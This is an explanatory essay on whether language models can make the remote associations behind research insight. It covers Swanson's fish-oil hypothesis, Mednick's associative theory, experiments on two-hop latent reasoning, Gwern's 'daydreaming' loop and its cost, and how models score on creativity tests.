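# Can language models produce the remote associations behind research insight?

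## What a remote association is and why research may need one

A remote association is a link between two ideas that people seldom think of together, made because it solves or explains something. Psychologists have studied such links since the 1960s as a possible source of creative thought, and some well-known inventions and medical findings seem to have come from them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now propose research ideas as well as answer questions. Experiments have only recently begun to show whether these models can make remote associations good enough to use in research.

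### Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made a medical discovery by reading papers. He was interested in Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers spasm in the cold and cut off blood flow. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (2019) recounts how Swanson worked through the titles of papers by hand. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients tend to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump together easily. Papers on fish oil reported that one of its fatty acids reduces both. Swanson was the first to connect these findings, and he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

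*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes the general method. C is the disease, A is the substance, and B is whatever connects them, here the properties of blood. One set of papers links A to B, and another links B to C. If no paper links A to C, the published record implies a hypothesis that nobody has stated. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". To find more of it, a searcher collects titles about C and titles about A, lists the terms that occur in both sets, and gives the list to an expert.

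The inference is much weaker than a proof. Fish oil could thin the blood too little to matter, or the viscosity could be a by-product of Raynaud's rather than part of its cause. Any two medical literatures also share many words, so when Swanson and his collaborator Neil Smalheiser wrote ARROWSMITH, a program to automate part of the search, they had to give it a hand-made list of several thousand words to ignore, a cutoff based on word frequency, and a way to restrict the search to categories such as dietary factors. An expert still had to judge the remaining terms.

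Within a few years, Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College tested the fish-oil idea in a double-blind trial. They gave 32 patients either fish-oil or olive-oil capsules and timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in a finger. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Twenty patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, had an attack in the first session. Cold later failed to bring on an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease, did not benefit.

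In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) took the trial as support for his larger claim that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. That seems fair, although the trial was small and its results were barely statistically significant. The trial also narrowed his hypothesis to one group of patients.

### Mednick's theory of creative thinking

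The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick based a general theory of creativity on connections of this kind in *The associative basis of the creative process* (1962). *Revisiting Mednick’s Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies* (Benedek and Neubauer, 2013) quotes his definition of creative thinking as "the forming of associative elements into new combinations" that either meet some requirement or are useful in some way. By this definition, the more remote the elements are from one another, the more creative the process or solution. A pair of unrelated words therefore doesn't qualify unless the pairing serves some purpose.

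Mednick named three ways such a combination can arise: serendipity, when chance brings the elements together; similarity, when one resembles the other; and mediation, when a third element connects them. Swanson's discovery is a clear example of mediation, with blood viscosity as the third element.

Mednick explained why some people are better at this than others with the "associative hierarchy", the list of a person's associations to a word, ranked by strength. In a steep hierarchy one or two responses dominate, so a person given "table" thinks of "chair" and little else. In a flat hierarchy the strengths are more even, and "leg" or "food" also has a reasonable chance of coming to mind. Mednick held that creative people have flatter hierarchies. They should therefore respond more slowly at first, because no single response dominates, but keep going for longer and reach less common associations.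 He also turned the definition into a test, the Remote Associates Test, which asks for one word that links three others.

The theory is well known but less well confirmed. Benedek and Neubauer asked 150 students to write down everything that came to mind in a minute for each of six words. They then compared the most creative third with the least creative third, measuring creativity by a divergent-thinking task (producing many different answers to an open question) and by the students' own reports. The two groups' hierarchies were practically the same. For example, both thought of "car" about equally often when they read "street". The creative students were faster, at about 16 associations a minute against 13. Everybody's associations grow less common as the minute goes on, so the faster students got to the uncommon ones sooner. Speed explained most of the difference in how unusual their answers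 were. The participants were ordinary students, so the finding may not carry over to exceptional scientists, and the method could compare only fairly common responses. But the study suggests that a person can reach remote ideas by getting through the obvious ones quickly, without any special organisation of memory.

Later psychologists replaced the ranked list with a network in which each concept is a node linked to related concepts, and thinking of one concept activates its neighbours. The remoteness of two concepts is the number of steps between them. Kenett, Anaki and Faust (2014), in *Investigating the structure of semantic networks in low and high creative persons*, built such networks from free associations to 96 words and found that the less creative group's network was more spread out and broke into more separate parts. *How Knowledge Structure and Form Shape Scientific Divergent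 Thinking* (2026) similarly found that science learners whose knowledge networks had shorter paths and tighter clusters were better at finding varied applications for what they had learned. However, *Evidence against a relation between bilingualism and creativity* (2020) found no correlation between the usual network measures and creativity in 92 people. The network is still a useful way to picture remoteness, but whether it explains who is creative remains in dispute.

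### Finding, relating and selecting

The phrase "making a remote association" covers three abilities that can occur separately. *Finding* means bringing two distant ideas to mind at once. *Relating* means seeing which of the many relations between them matters. *Selecting* means knowing that the result is worth pursuing.

Finding remote pairs of ideas is easy. A list of 10,000 nouns contains almost 50 million pairs, most of them remote, and a few lines of code can print them in random order. If the first pair is "sourdough" and "bridge", the two are related in many ways. Both can crack, for instance. A more promising relation is that bakers tap the bottom of a loaf and listen for a hollow sound to tell whether it is done, and a hollow sound from a concrete bridge deck would show that its layers had separated. So perhaps engineers should tap bridges. The reasoning is sound, but the idea is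 useless because bridge inspectors already do this with hammers and chains, though somebody who knew nothing about bridges might have thought it brilliant.

*Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard distinction in the psychology of analogy between surface and structural mappings. The sun and the nucleus of an atom are both round, a surface likeness that supports no further inferences. In the classic solar-system picture of the atom, each is also a central body that attracts smaller orbiting ones, a structural likeness from which a physicist can infer more. People are poor at retrieving structural matches. After reading about a hawk that stops a hunter's attacks by giving him feathers, they are more readily reminded of a story about an eagle and a sportsman than of one about a small country that placates a hostile neighbour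 by offering to sell it computers. Yet when they see both stories, they rate the one about the countries as the sounder match.

Selection has its own theory, slightly older than Mednick's. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as "blind variation and selective retention". The mind produces variations without knowing which will work, and a separate step keeps the good ones. Simonton (2022), who defends a version of this view, notes that Mednick's paper has been cited far more, and suggests this is partly because it came with a test. Relying on that test may have a drawback, since a word puzzle has a known answer and the person solving it can usually tell when they have found it, while researchers seldom can. Bekhuis describes how developers of literature-mining programs kept testing whether their software could rediscover Swanson's findings, partly because they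 had no agreed way, other than expert opinion, to tell whether a new hypothesis was any good.

### How much of research is association

None of this shows that research needs remote associations. The best evidence that it often does comes from very large studies of published papers.

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) examined the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. It compared how often papers cited each pair of journals with how often chance alone would produce that pair. Among papers with mostly conventional references plus a few unusual pairings, 9.11 percent became "hits", meaning they were among the most-cited 5 percent. The rate was 5.33 percent for papers with unusual pairings but without mostly conventional references, hardly better than average, and 2.05 percent for papers with neither. A distant idea seems to help a paper most when the rest of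 the work is conventional.

Shi and Evans (2019), in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, measured novelty more directly. They trained a statistical model on earlier papers to estimate how likely a given set of concepts is to appear together, and defined the novelty of a combination *h* as its surprisal:

novelty(*h*) = −log Σ<sub>*d*</sub> Π<sub>*i*∈*h*</sub> θ<sub>*id*</sub>

Here θ<sub>*id*</sub> is the probability that concept *i* belongs to hidden dimension *d*, which is roughly a topic. When the concepts in a paper have no topic in common, the sum is close to zero and the novelty is large. Biomedical papers with the most surprising mix of concepts were about twice as likely as a random paper to reach the top tenth by citations. Those that also drew on a surprising mix of journals were about five times as likely. The strongest sign of success was a team publishing for an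 audience far from its own field. Swanson, an information scientist writing about circulation, would fit that description.

Citations measure attention, and both studies covered only published papers, so they left out distant combinations that failed or that every reviewer thought were nonsense. The studies therefore support the claim that successful work often contains a distant combination, but they provide very little evidence about how likely any particular one is to succeed.

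Research insight also takes more than connecting ideas. Somebody has to choose the problem, and an unexpected tool doesn't make a dull problem interesting. *Embedding or bridging?* (2026), a study of papers that apply AI to science, measures the novelty of a paper's problem separately from how broadly the paper recombines existing knowledge. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) divides novelty by whether it lies in the theory, the method or the results. Some discoveries begin with an anomaly, an observation that nobody expected. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called reasoning from such an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it "abduction". Other discoveries depend on forming a new concept. A narrow sense of "association" is more useful here, because a model could be good at connecting distant fields but bad at noticing that a measurement looks wrong. Some psychologists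 would say that even a new concept combines older ones, and perhaps it does, but in that broad sense almost any thought is an association.

### Language models and the measures of an idea

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing from nearly every field. They usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks such as writing code or running experiments. Swanson had to find his second literature, but a large model has probably processed both already. Liu and colleagues give this breadth as a reason to expect that models might make remote associations without the bottlenecks that limit people.

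The question matters in practice because AI developers hope to hand over much of their research to language models, including alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. People would still have to supply the ideas if a model could run experiments but not find new connections. A model that produced thousands of connections but couldn't tell the good ones from the bad would need experts to sort them, and the pace of research would then depend on how fast those experts could read.

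Researchers who compare ideas from models with ideas from people mainly measure rated novelty, checked novelty and feasibility. *Novelty* is how far an idea differs from what is already known. Rated novelty is reviewers' judgment of that difference, and checked novelty is what a search of earlier work supports. Reviewers could rate the bridge-tapping idea as highly novel, but it would fail a search of earlier work. *Feasibility* is how likely it is that someone could carry out the project as described with ordinary resources. Making an idea more novel can make it less feasible, so Liu and colleagues had judges score originality and feasibility separately.

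*Execution* means carrying out the idea so that people can judge it by its results. It is the most expensive of the measures and the hardest to dispute. Swanson could check the novelty of the fish-oil hypothesis in a library, and its feasibility was never much in doubt, since a trial needed little more than capsules, cold water and a way to measure blood flow. But only the trial could show that the idea worked for one kind of Raynaud's and not the other.

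## Why facts that a model knows may never be brought together

A large model trained on both of Swanson's literatures might be expected to propose links like his without help. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), asked why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. Tyler Cowen, the economist who writes the blog, had answered in 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them", but said in the 2025 post that he was now less sure.

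In 2026, language models began to produce research results by making remote associations. Most notably, a model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with tools from a distant field. But such a success doesn't explain why there were none for so long, or how much work the next one will take.

### Gwern's two explanations

The essayist Gwern Branwen took up Patel's question in *LLM Daydreaming*. He argued that because tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously since November 2022, there should have been a few major insights, even if these are very rare. He suggested two possible causes for their absence.

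One reason is that a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, generally stay fixed after training, although developers could update them during use. A model that works on a problem today therefore starts from the same place tomorrow. Gwern compares such a model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, and says he knows of no such person who produced a major novelty.

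The other reason is that a model computes only when somebody gives it a task. People keep thinking between tasks, and sometimes they have an idea unrelated to what they were doing. Neuroscientists associate this mind-wandering with the default mode network, a set of brain regions that is active when a person isn't concentrating on anything. Gwern suspects that the brain spends its idle time testing pairs of memories for interesting connections. His evidence is mostly introspective. For instance, the idea for his essay came to him while he was writing about the look of video games.

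Fixed weights can't be the whole explanation, although Gwern argues that a mind that can't learn is confined to what is known or almost known, and so can't produce anything impressively new. Every fact behind Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis was already in print when he put them together, so a fixed memory that held the two literatures they came from would have been enough. Fixed weights probably matter more in research that takes months, where each failed attempt should change the next one.

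Whether a model does its thinking between tasks or during one seems unimportant, because anyone willing to pay for the same search could run it as an ordinary task. As an explanation, the lack of thinking between tasks is therefore close to Cowen's quip that nobody had asked.

### The daydreaming loop and its price

Gwern proposed a program that would do the asking. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw two facts at random from a store.
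2. Prompt a model to find a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a shared problem or a contradiction.
3. Prompt a model to act as a critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the ideas that score well to the store, so that later draws can combine them with other facts.

The last step lets the loop build on its earlier ideas, since adding one idea to a store of *n* facts creates *n* new pairs. It is also why Gwern thinks pairs are enough. The loop can combine three facts in two stages, as long as two of them make an idea worth storing. It would miss combinations that are interesting only when all three facts are present, but he guesses that these are too rare to be worth searching for.

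The scheme relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce. Gwern himself worries about this, and calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial". If the critic tends to approve some kind of nonsense, a generator that runs for long enough will produce it, and it will go into the store.

A set of *n* facts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a million facts form about 500 billion pairs. As an illustration with round numbers, if the model handled 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) for each pair and a million tokens cost one dollar, each pair would cost a fifth of a cent and the full set would cost about a billion dollars.

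The cost of one good idea is the cost of a pair divided by the hit rate, the fraction of pairs that lead to something good. A good idea costs $20 if the hit rate is one in 10,000, which is cheap, but $2,000 if it is one in a million and $2 million if it is one in a billion. At one in a billion, the entire store would contain only about 500 good pairs. These rates differ by a factor of up to 100,000, and nobody knows which is closest to the truth.

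Gwern guesses, based on the human brain, that the ratio of daydreaming to ordinary work is at most about 20 to 1. He doubts that many users would pay 20 times as much for an occasional insight, and calls the extra expense the "daydreaming tax". He suggests that AI companies might pay it in bulk and then train cheaper models on the results. He also sees no easy way to save money by searching only the likely pairs of facts, because the important pairs may be unlikely ones.

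### Combining facts stored in the weights

The loop copies both facts into the prompt, even though the model learned them in training, because facts in its weights are much harder to combine than facts in the prompt.

Most of the evidence comes from "two-hop" questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" The performer, John Lennon, is the bridge to the answer, Yoko Ono, but the question doesn't name him. A model that writes out the middle step usually gets such questions right. If it has to answer immediately, it often fails, even when it can answer each half separately.

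*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) examined 45,595 prompts of this kind, covering 52 types of fact, to see whether models passed through the bridge internally. For up to 23 percent of the types, it found strong evidence that the models did so in more than 80 percent of cases. Famous facts are ambiguous evidence, though, because the training text may contain the complete answer. Many web pages, for example, mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together.

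Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing 693 trios of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace. Russ, for example, is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models on the separate facts, with each fact worded in 30 different ways. For 450 of the trios, the training also included the question of where the person's spouse was born, with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. They tested the models on the other 243. All four did well when they wrote out the steps but scored at chance when they didn't. For the two models whose answer probabilities the researchers could measure, the correct answer was no more probable without written steps than an answer taken from a different question.

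Performance rose above chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when only one of them was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. It answered about 20 percent of such questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. It knew the real-world fact about 65 percent of the time, so it combined roughly a third of the pairs that it could have. Models can therefore sometimes combine separately learned facts without written reasoning, but they do so unreliably.

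A model passes text through a series of layers, so to combine two facts it has to look up the first in an earlier layer than the second. Balesni and colleagues tried forcing the facts into layers in the right order, but it didn't help. They hypothesize that the difficulty comes from the two roles played by the bridge, the entity that links the facts. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to use "Hay" as an input. The model's internal forms of "Hay" may not match in these two roles. Writing the name down avoids the mismatch, because the output then becomes part of the input.

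Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found something very similar in a small network trained from scratch on artificial symbols. The network saw every fact during training, but saw combinations for only some of them. Afterwards it could make new combinations if the second fact had already served as a second step in training, but its accuracy stayed near chance if that fact had only ever appeared alone. The lower layers identified the bridge correctly in both cases. The failure was in the upper layers, because single facts had trained them only to convert a finished answer into output, not to look anything up. When the researchers changed the design so that the signal passed through the same layers twice, the network succeeded on every kind of test question. A different architecture therefore largely repairs the failure, at least in small networks.

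Ordinary training on more text gives models only limited help in combining facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and attributes such as a birthday and an employer. Their models recalled 97 percent of the single facts but answered about 1 percent of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people, in nine formats. Accuracy on new questions about those people rose to 76 percent in the best case, but it never exceeded 2 percent for people who had appeared only in their own separate biographies. The models had apparently learned associations for particular people but no general method of combining facts.

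This is a problem for remote associations. Balesni and colleagues point out that the facts their models combined easily were ones that humans had already connected by putting them in the same document. Before 1986, for example, no document had brought fish oil and Raynaud's together.

### What newer models and written reasoning have changed

The invented-people models were tiny by current standards, the largest having 774 million parameters. Large recent models do much better on real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) He chose pairings that were unlikely to occur in any training text, and arranged the questions so that always giving the commonest answer would score under 5 percent. The models had to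 answer without written steps:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The models improved a lot when the prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-hop questions from 46 to 60 percent, presumably because the extra text let it do more computation before answering.

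These results don't necessarily contradict the ones from small models. People have written about element 86 in many contexts, some of which surely combine facts, whereas each invented person in the unlucky group had only a biography. But the table does show that the weakness isn't permanent. In 2023 the researcher Leo Gao guessed that future models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps, and proposed testing them by asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Greenblatt reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly all 128 times it was asked.

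Most strong models also now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Once a model has written down the link between two facts, the two-hop problem mostly goes away.

But a two-hop question helps a model a great deal by giving it the starting point and the links to follow. A two-hop version of Swanson's problem would be "Which substance reduces the property of blood that is raised in Raynaud's?" Swanson had no such question to work from. He had to pick viscosity out of everything known about the patients, and fish oil out of everything known to affect viscosity. In the terms used earlier, two-hop experiments test a model's ability to relate ideas after somebody else has done most of the finding.

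### Toy tasks with no question

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks that come closer to finding remote associations. Its starting example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever invented it had to choose "shoes" and "spies" with the punchline already in mind, even though the punchline comes last.

In the *sibling discovery* task, a hidden network contains parents, each linked to several children. The model sees examples that list two children followed by their shared parent, and must then produce new ones. The network never appears in the prompt, so the model has to store it in its weights. In *triangle discovery*, which is harder, the model must produce three items that are all linked to one another. The other two tasks, *circle construction* and *line construction*, require no stored knowledge. The model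 writes a scrambled list of links that would form a circle or a line when put in order.

The score is the fraction of a model's outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. For a set of outputs *T* and training set *S*,

score(*T*) = (number of distinct valid outputs in *T* that are not in *S*) / (number of outputs in *T*)

A model that repeats one brilliant answer a thousand times therefore scores close to zero.

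Developers normally train a model to predict each token from the correct tokens before it. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that this works badly when the model must name two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. Because the children come first, the model learns to predict the parent from what they have in common, which doesn't help it choose the children. It then has to learn directly which children go together, rather than learning to pick a parent and then any two of its children. If there are *m* parents with *n* children each, learning the pairs directly takes about *m* × *n*<sup>2</sup> facts, while picking the parent first takes about *m* × *n*. With 50 children per parent, the direct method needs about 50 times as much data.

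The researchers compared normal training with two methods that make a model predict many tokens together. "Teacherless" training hides the earlier correct tokens so the model can't rely on them. Diffusion models start from a fully masked sequence and fill it in over several rounds. On the two discovery tasks, adding teacherless training raised the score of Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, almost fivefold. A small diffusion model scored up to five times as high as a normally trained model of similar size. Teacherless training helped models of that size little or not at all. In nearly every setting, the main failing of the normally trained models was reciting training examples.

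Another method was to put an unrelated string of random characters in front of each training example, then give the model a fresh random string for each new output. The outputs became varied and original, even when the model always chose the most probable next token. This worked as well as the usual method of adding randomness to the choice of each token, and sometimes better. Nobody quite knows why. One possible reason is that the string makes the model settle on a single idea at the start, whereas it usually has to keep several possibilities open as it writes.

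These are small, artificial tasks, and the "new" connections have exactly the same form as the ones in training. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data, and when they tried news summaries, the gain in variety was slight. So the experiments show that normal training is an inefficient way to learn to find hidden connections, but they are far from showing that it can't be done. They also leave out models that write down their reasoning. The researchers doubt that this would help, because it might amount to trying every candidate in turn, and a large space has far too many to try, as with the 500 billion pairs mentioned earlier.

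### What happened when people built the loop

The software engineer Sean Goedecke had been trying to build something like Gwern's loop before the essay appeared. His *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas* reports that five leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, tended to propose vague connections when given pairs of random ideas. Given fungal networks and touch-screens, a model might suggest touch-screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium", without specifying what such a screen would be.

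Even getting random facts from a model was difficult. Goedecke kept getting the same few, so he collected them by hand, asking for twenty facts about one discipline at a time. He also tried adding bits of poetry and prose to the prompt to make the output more creative, but this had no effect.

It helped to restrict the facts to mechanisms and to give the system a specific problem to solve. He chose a problem he knew well, because he often couldn't tell whether an idea about an unfamiliar subject was any good. After these changes, the system produced "a few genuinely novel ideas" that looked promising to him. He concluded, "It kind of works!", and thought he would pay for a version about 30 percent better.

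An experiment by a programmer called zby suggests that the difficulty lies in choosing which concepts to combine. In *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline*, zby gave DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a hand-picked set of concepts to see whether they could reinvent the daydreaming loop. Some of the models' essays did describe the loop, including its generator, critic and feedback. But someone who already knew the answer had chosen the concepts, and there are about 166 million ways to choose even three concepts from a list of a thousand.

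The yield seems to be low when no human does the choosing. *Daydream // Residue* (2026) is the public output of a loop built on Gwern's design. The loop runs on a schedule, samples a personal collection of notes and articles, and looks for mechanisms that appear under different names in unrelated fields. "Most runs produce nothing", according to its overview. The published results are short essays on themes such as naming and modularity, which may be pleasant to read but are hard to test.

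Research groups have built more elaborate versions. *Deep Ideation* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random draw with a network of scientific concepts that records which keywords occur together and how they relate, and it trains its critic on real reviewers' feedback. This should produce fewer far-fetched combinations, but it may also steer the search back toward pairs that researchers have already tried. *ReMIND* (2026) uses a "wake" module to give a steady, conventional answer and a "dream" module to generate with a lot of randomness, followed by a separate evaluation. It measured success by semantic distance, a number for how unrelated two texts are, and by novelty scores from other models. An arbitrary pairing such as sourdough and bridges would score well on semantic distance, and perhaps on novelty too.

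Some tools now also work between tasks. The personal blog *Ongoing Experiment* describes an agent that reviews the day's work each night and looks for links across projects. According to the blog, a few of these nightly observations changed how its author works. The blog also says that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code gained a similar feature called "Auto Dream" in March 2026.

### Inability or unpaid search

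Goedecke's *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* rejected the argument that models are incapable of new ideas because they only predict text like their training data. He noted that people also form ideas from what they have read and experienced. He thought it more likely that nobody had built the right software around the models, since programmers had put enormous effort into coding tools and hardly any into tools for having ideas. He was most troubled that models had produced nothing very interesting in mathematics when he wrote, even though they need no laboratory for it, but that objection no longer holds.

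The laboratory results fit his view fairly well. Models show a real weakness when both facts are in the weights and they must answer at once, but the weakness shrinks or disappears when the facts are in the prompt. If a model can relate two ideas once it has both in the prompt, it has the ability and lacks a search that would bring them together. Still, "nobody paid" doesn't fully explain the problem. The people who built loops did spend a little money, and the ideas they got were mostly vague. A much larger budget would have produced more ideas of the same kind.

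Starting from a specific problem, which Goedecke found helps, also reduces the number of pairs to search. Swanson started from Raynaud's rather than searching all pairs of medical topics. With one side fixed, a store of a million facts gives a million pairs instead of 500 billion. At a fifth of a cent each, they cost $2,000, which many laboratories would pay for one good hypothesis.

An expert would then have to find the good idea among the bad ones. Suppose that one of a million ideas is good and that a critic screening them wrongly passes 1 percent of the bad ones. The expert would receive about 10,000 ideas and, at five minutes each, would need some 20 weeks of full-time reading. If the critic wrongly passed only one bad idea in 10,000, the reading would take about a day.

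A critic that good may be hard to train, because the human judgments it would learn from are inconsistent over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had a model generate 100 ideas for each of 63 researchers at Duke University and a model critic pick the best six. The researchers rated these, along with an idea taken from a published paper. The team then tuned the critic on the ratings and had it pick again. The new picks scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the score for the published idea, which hadn't changed, rose by 0.44 when the researchers rated it again, so the tuning probably didn't help. A single researcher's score for that idea would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the researcher's opinion had changed.

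## How models do on tests of association and analogy

Because people judge ideas slowly and inconsistently, many researchers have given models the short tests that psychologists use to measure creativity in people. Each takes a few minutes, and a computer can mark most of them. The best models now beat the average person on several of them, but there is little evidence that high scores correlate with good research ideas.

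### Three tests from psychology

In Mednick's Remote Associates Test, the test-taker looks for a word that links three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "swiss" and "cake". The score is the percentage of items answered correctly. The test measures convergent thinking (finding the one answer that fits).

Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues tested about 50 models on 30 of these items in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026). GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and two others got 29 right, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, got none. The items come from a set that psychologists published in 2003, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

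The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Its score is their average semantic distance. To measure this, a program represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers derived from the contexts in which the word occurs. Words that occur in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine:

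score = 100 × average of (1 − cos(*w*<sub>*i*</sub>, *w*<sub>*j*</sub>)) over all pairs of words

In an example with made-up distances, somebody answers "cat", "dog" and "justice". The distances are 0.20 between cat and dog, 0.90 between cat and justice, and 0.85 between dog and justice. The average is 0.65, so the score is 65. Replacing "dog" with "volcano", which is 0.85 from cat and 0.95 from justice, raises the score to 90. Ten words make 45 pairs, although scorers usually count only the first seven valid words.

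People average 78.4 on this test, with a standard deviation of 6.4. Of the 55 models that Schapiro and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 91.7, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, scored 78.9. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in fifty matches or beats GPT-5.4's average score.

The Alternate Uses Test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which 170 people lay in a brain scanner and reported their most original idea for each object. One person, given "kite", suggested "a paper to write on". Four raters scored each answer for creativity from 1 to 5, and its final score was their average. Most answers scored low, and the main analysis counted scores of 2 or more as highly creative.

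Judges have to score this test, so comparisons between people and models are harder to keep up to date. Ismayilzada and colleagues cite studies in which models matched or outperformed the average person. Liu and colleagues note that the most creative people can still outperform models on tests of this kind, although some of the studies they cite used models from 2023 and 2024.

### What the scores predict

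Schapiro and colleagues wanted to know whether models that do well on such tests also do well at creative work. They compared the test scores with seven existing benchmarks:

- Three measure creative writing. One uses votes by members of the public, and the other two use AI judges.
- Two measure the variety of a model's output when it answers the same open-ended request many times.
- One, called KOMBINE, measures how well a model connects random pairs of concepts.
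- One, LiveIdeaBench, gives the model a scientific keyword and asks for a research idea. AI judges rate the idea for originality, feasibility, clarity, fluency and flexibility.

A plain correlation between a creativity test and a benchmark could be misleading, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. The researchers therefore also calculated a measure they call specificity. They predicted each model's benchmark score from its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam in many subjects, and then correlated the creativity test scores with the part of the benchmark scores that MMLU-Pro didn't predict.

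For each of four benchmarks, the table gives the plain correlation and then the specificity. An asterisk marks a result that would be unlikely by chance (*p* < 0.05). The last two tests are newer variants.

| Test | Creative writing (public votes) | Variety of output (NoveltyBench) | Combining concepts (KOMBINE) | Research ideas (LiveIdeaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent Association Task | 0.49* → 0.39* | 0.06 → 0.08 | 0.69* → 0.32 | 0.23 → 0.20 |
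| Remote Associates Test | 0.62* → 0.15 | −0.02 → −0.01 | 0.58* → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.07 |
| Conditional Divergent Association Task | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.25 → 0.25 | −0.06 → −0.26 | 0.05 → −0.04 |
| Association chains (PACE) | 0.71* → 0.41* | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.70* → 0.22 | 0.44* → 0.28 |

Controlling for exam scores removes most of the Remote Associates Test's predictive power, so the test seems to be another measure of general ability. The Divergent Association Task still predicted all three creative-writing benchmarks after the same correction, so it measures something the exam does not.

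One might suspect that the correction makes every test look bad. The votes for creative writing correlate at 0.87 with the exam, which leaves little for any other test to explain. Schapiro and colleagues worked out how much room there is. If *v* is the test's plain correlation with the benchmark and *R* is the exam's, then

|specificity| ≤ *v*√(1 − *R*<sup>2</sup>) + |*R*|√(1 − *v*<sup>2</sup>)

A test that predicted the votes perfectly (*v* = 1) could have a specificity of at most √(1 − 0.87<sup>2</sup>), or about 0.49. The Remote Associates Test, with *v* = 0.62, could have had a specificity of up to about 0.99, but it reached only 0.15.

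None of the tests had a significant specificity for research ideas. That result comes from about 20 models, too few to detect a correlation much below 0.56, so a modest link could exist. The benchmark is also a weak measure of research insight, which may partly explain the lack of a significant result. It averages originality with qualities such as clarity, and nobody carries out the ideas.

### Why a test for people may fail for models

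The tests didn't predict variety of output either, which is odd for the Divergent Association Task, since it asks for variety. The reason is that models often repeated words from one list to the next. Schapiro and colleagues gave each model the test 40 times at each of several settings of randomness. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.4 included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40 lists at every setting. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, was the extreme case. It used only 13 different words in 40 lists of ten, and "basket" was in every list. Its average score was still 84.0, comfortably above the human mean.

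A person who names ten very different words can probably name ten others tomorrow, but a model may have learned only one good list. Schapiro and colleagues call this "jagged creativity", meaning that a model can produce one answer that joins distant concepts without being able to produce many different answers. They point out that Mednick allowed for something similar in people whose few dominant associations happen to be unusual.

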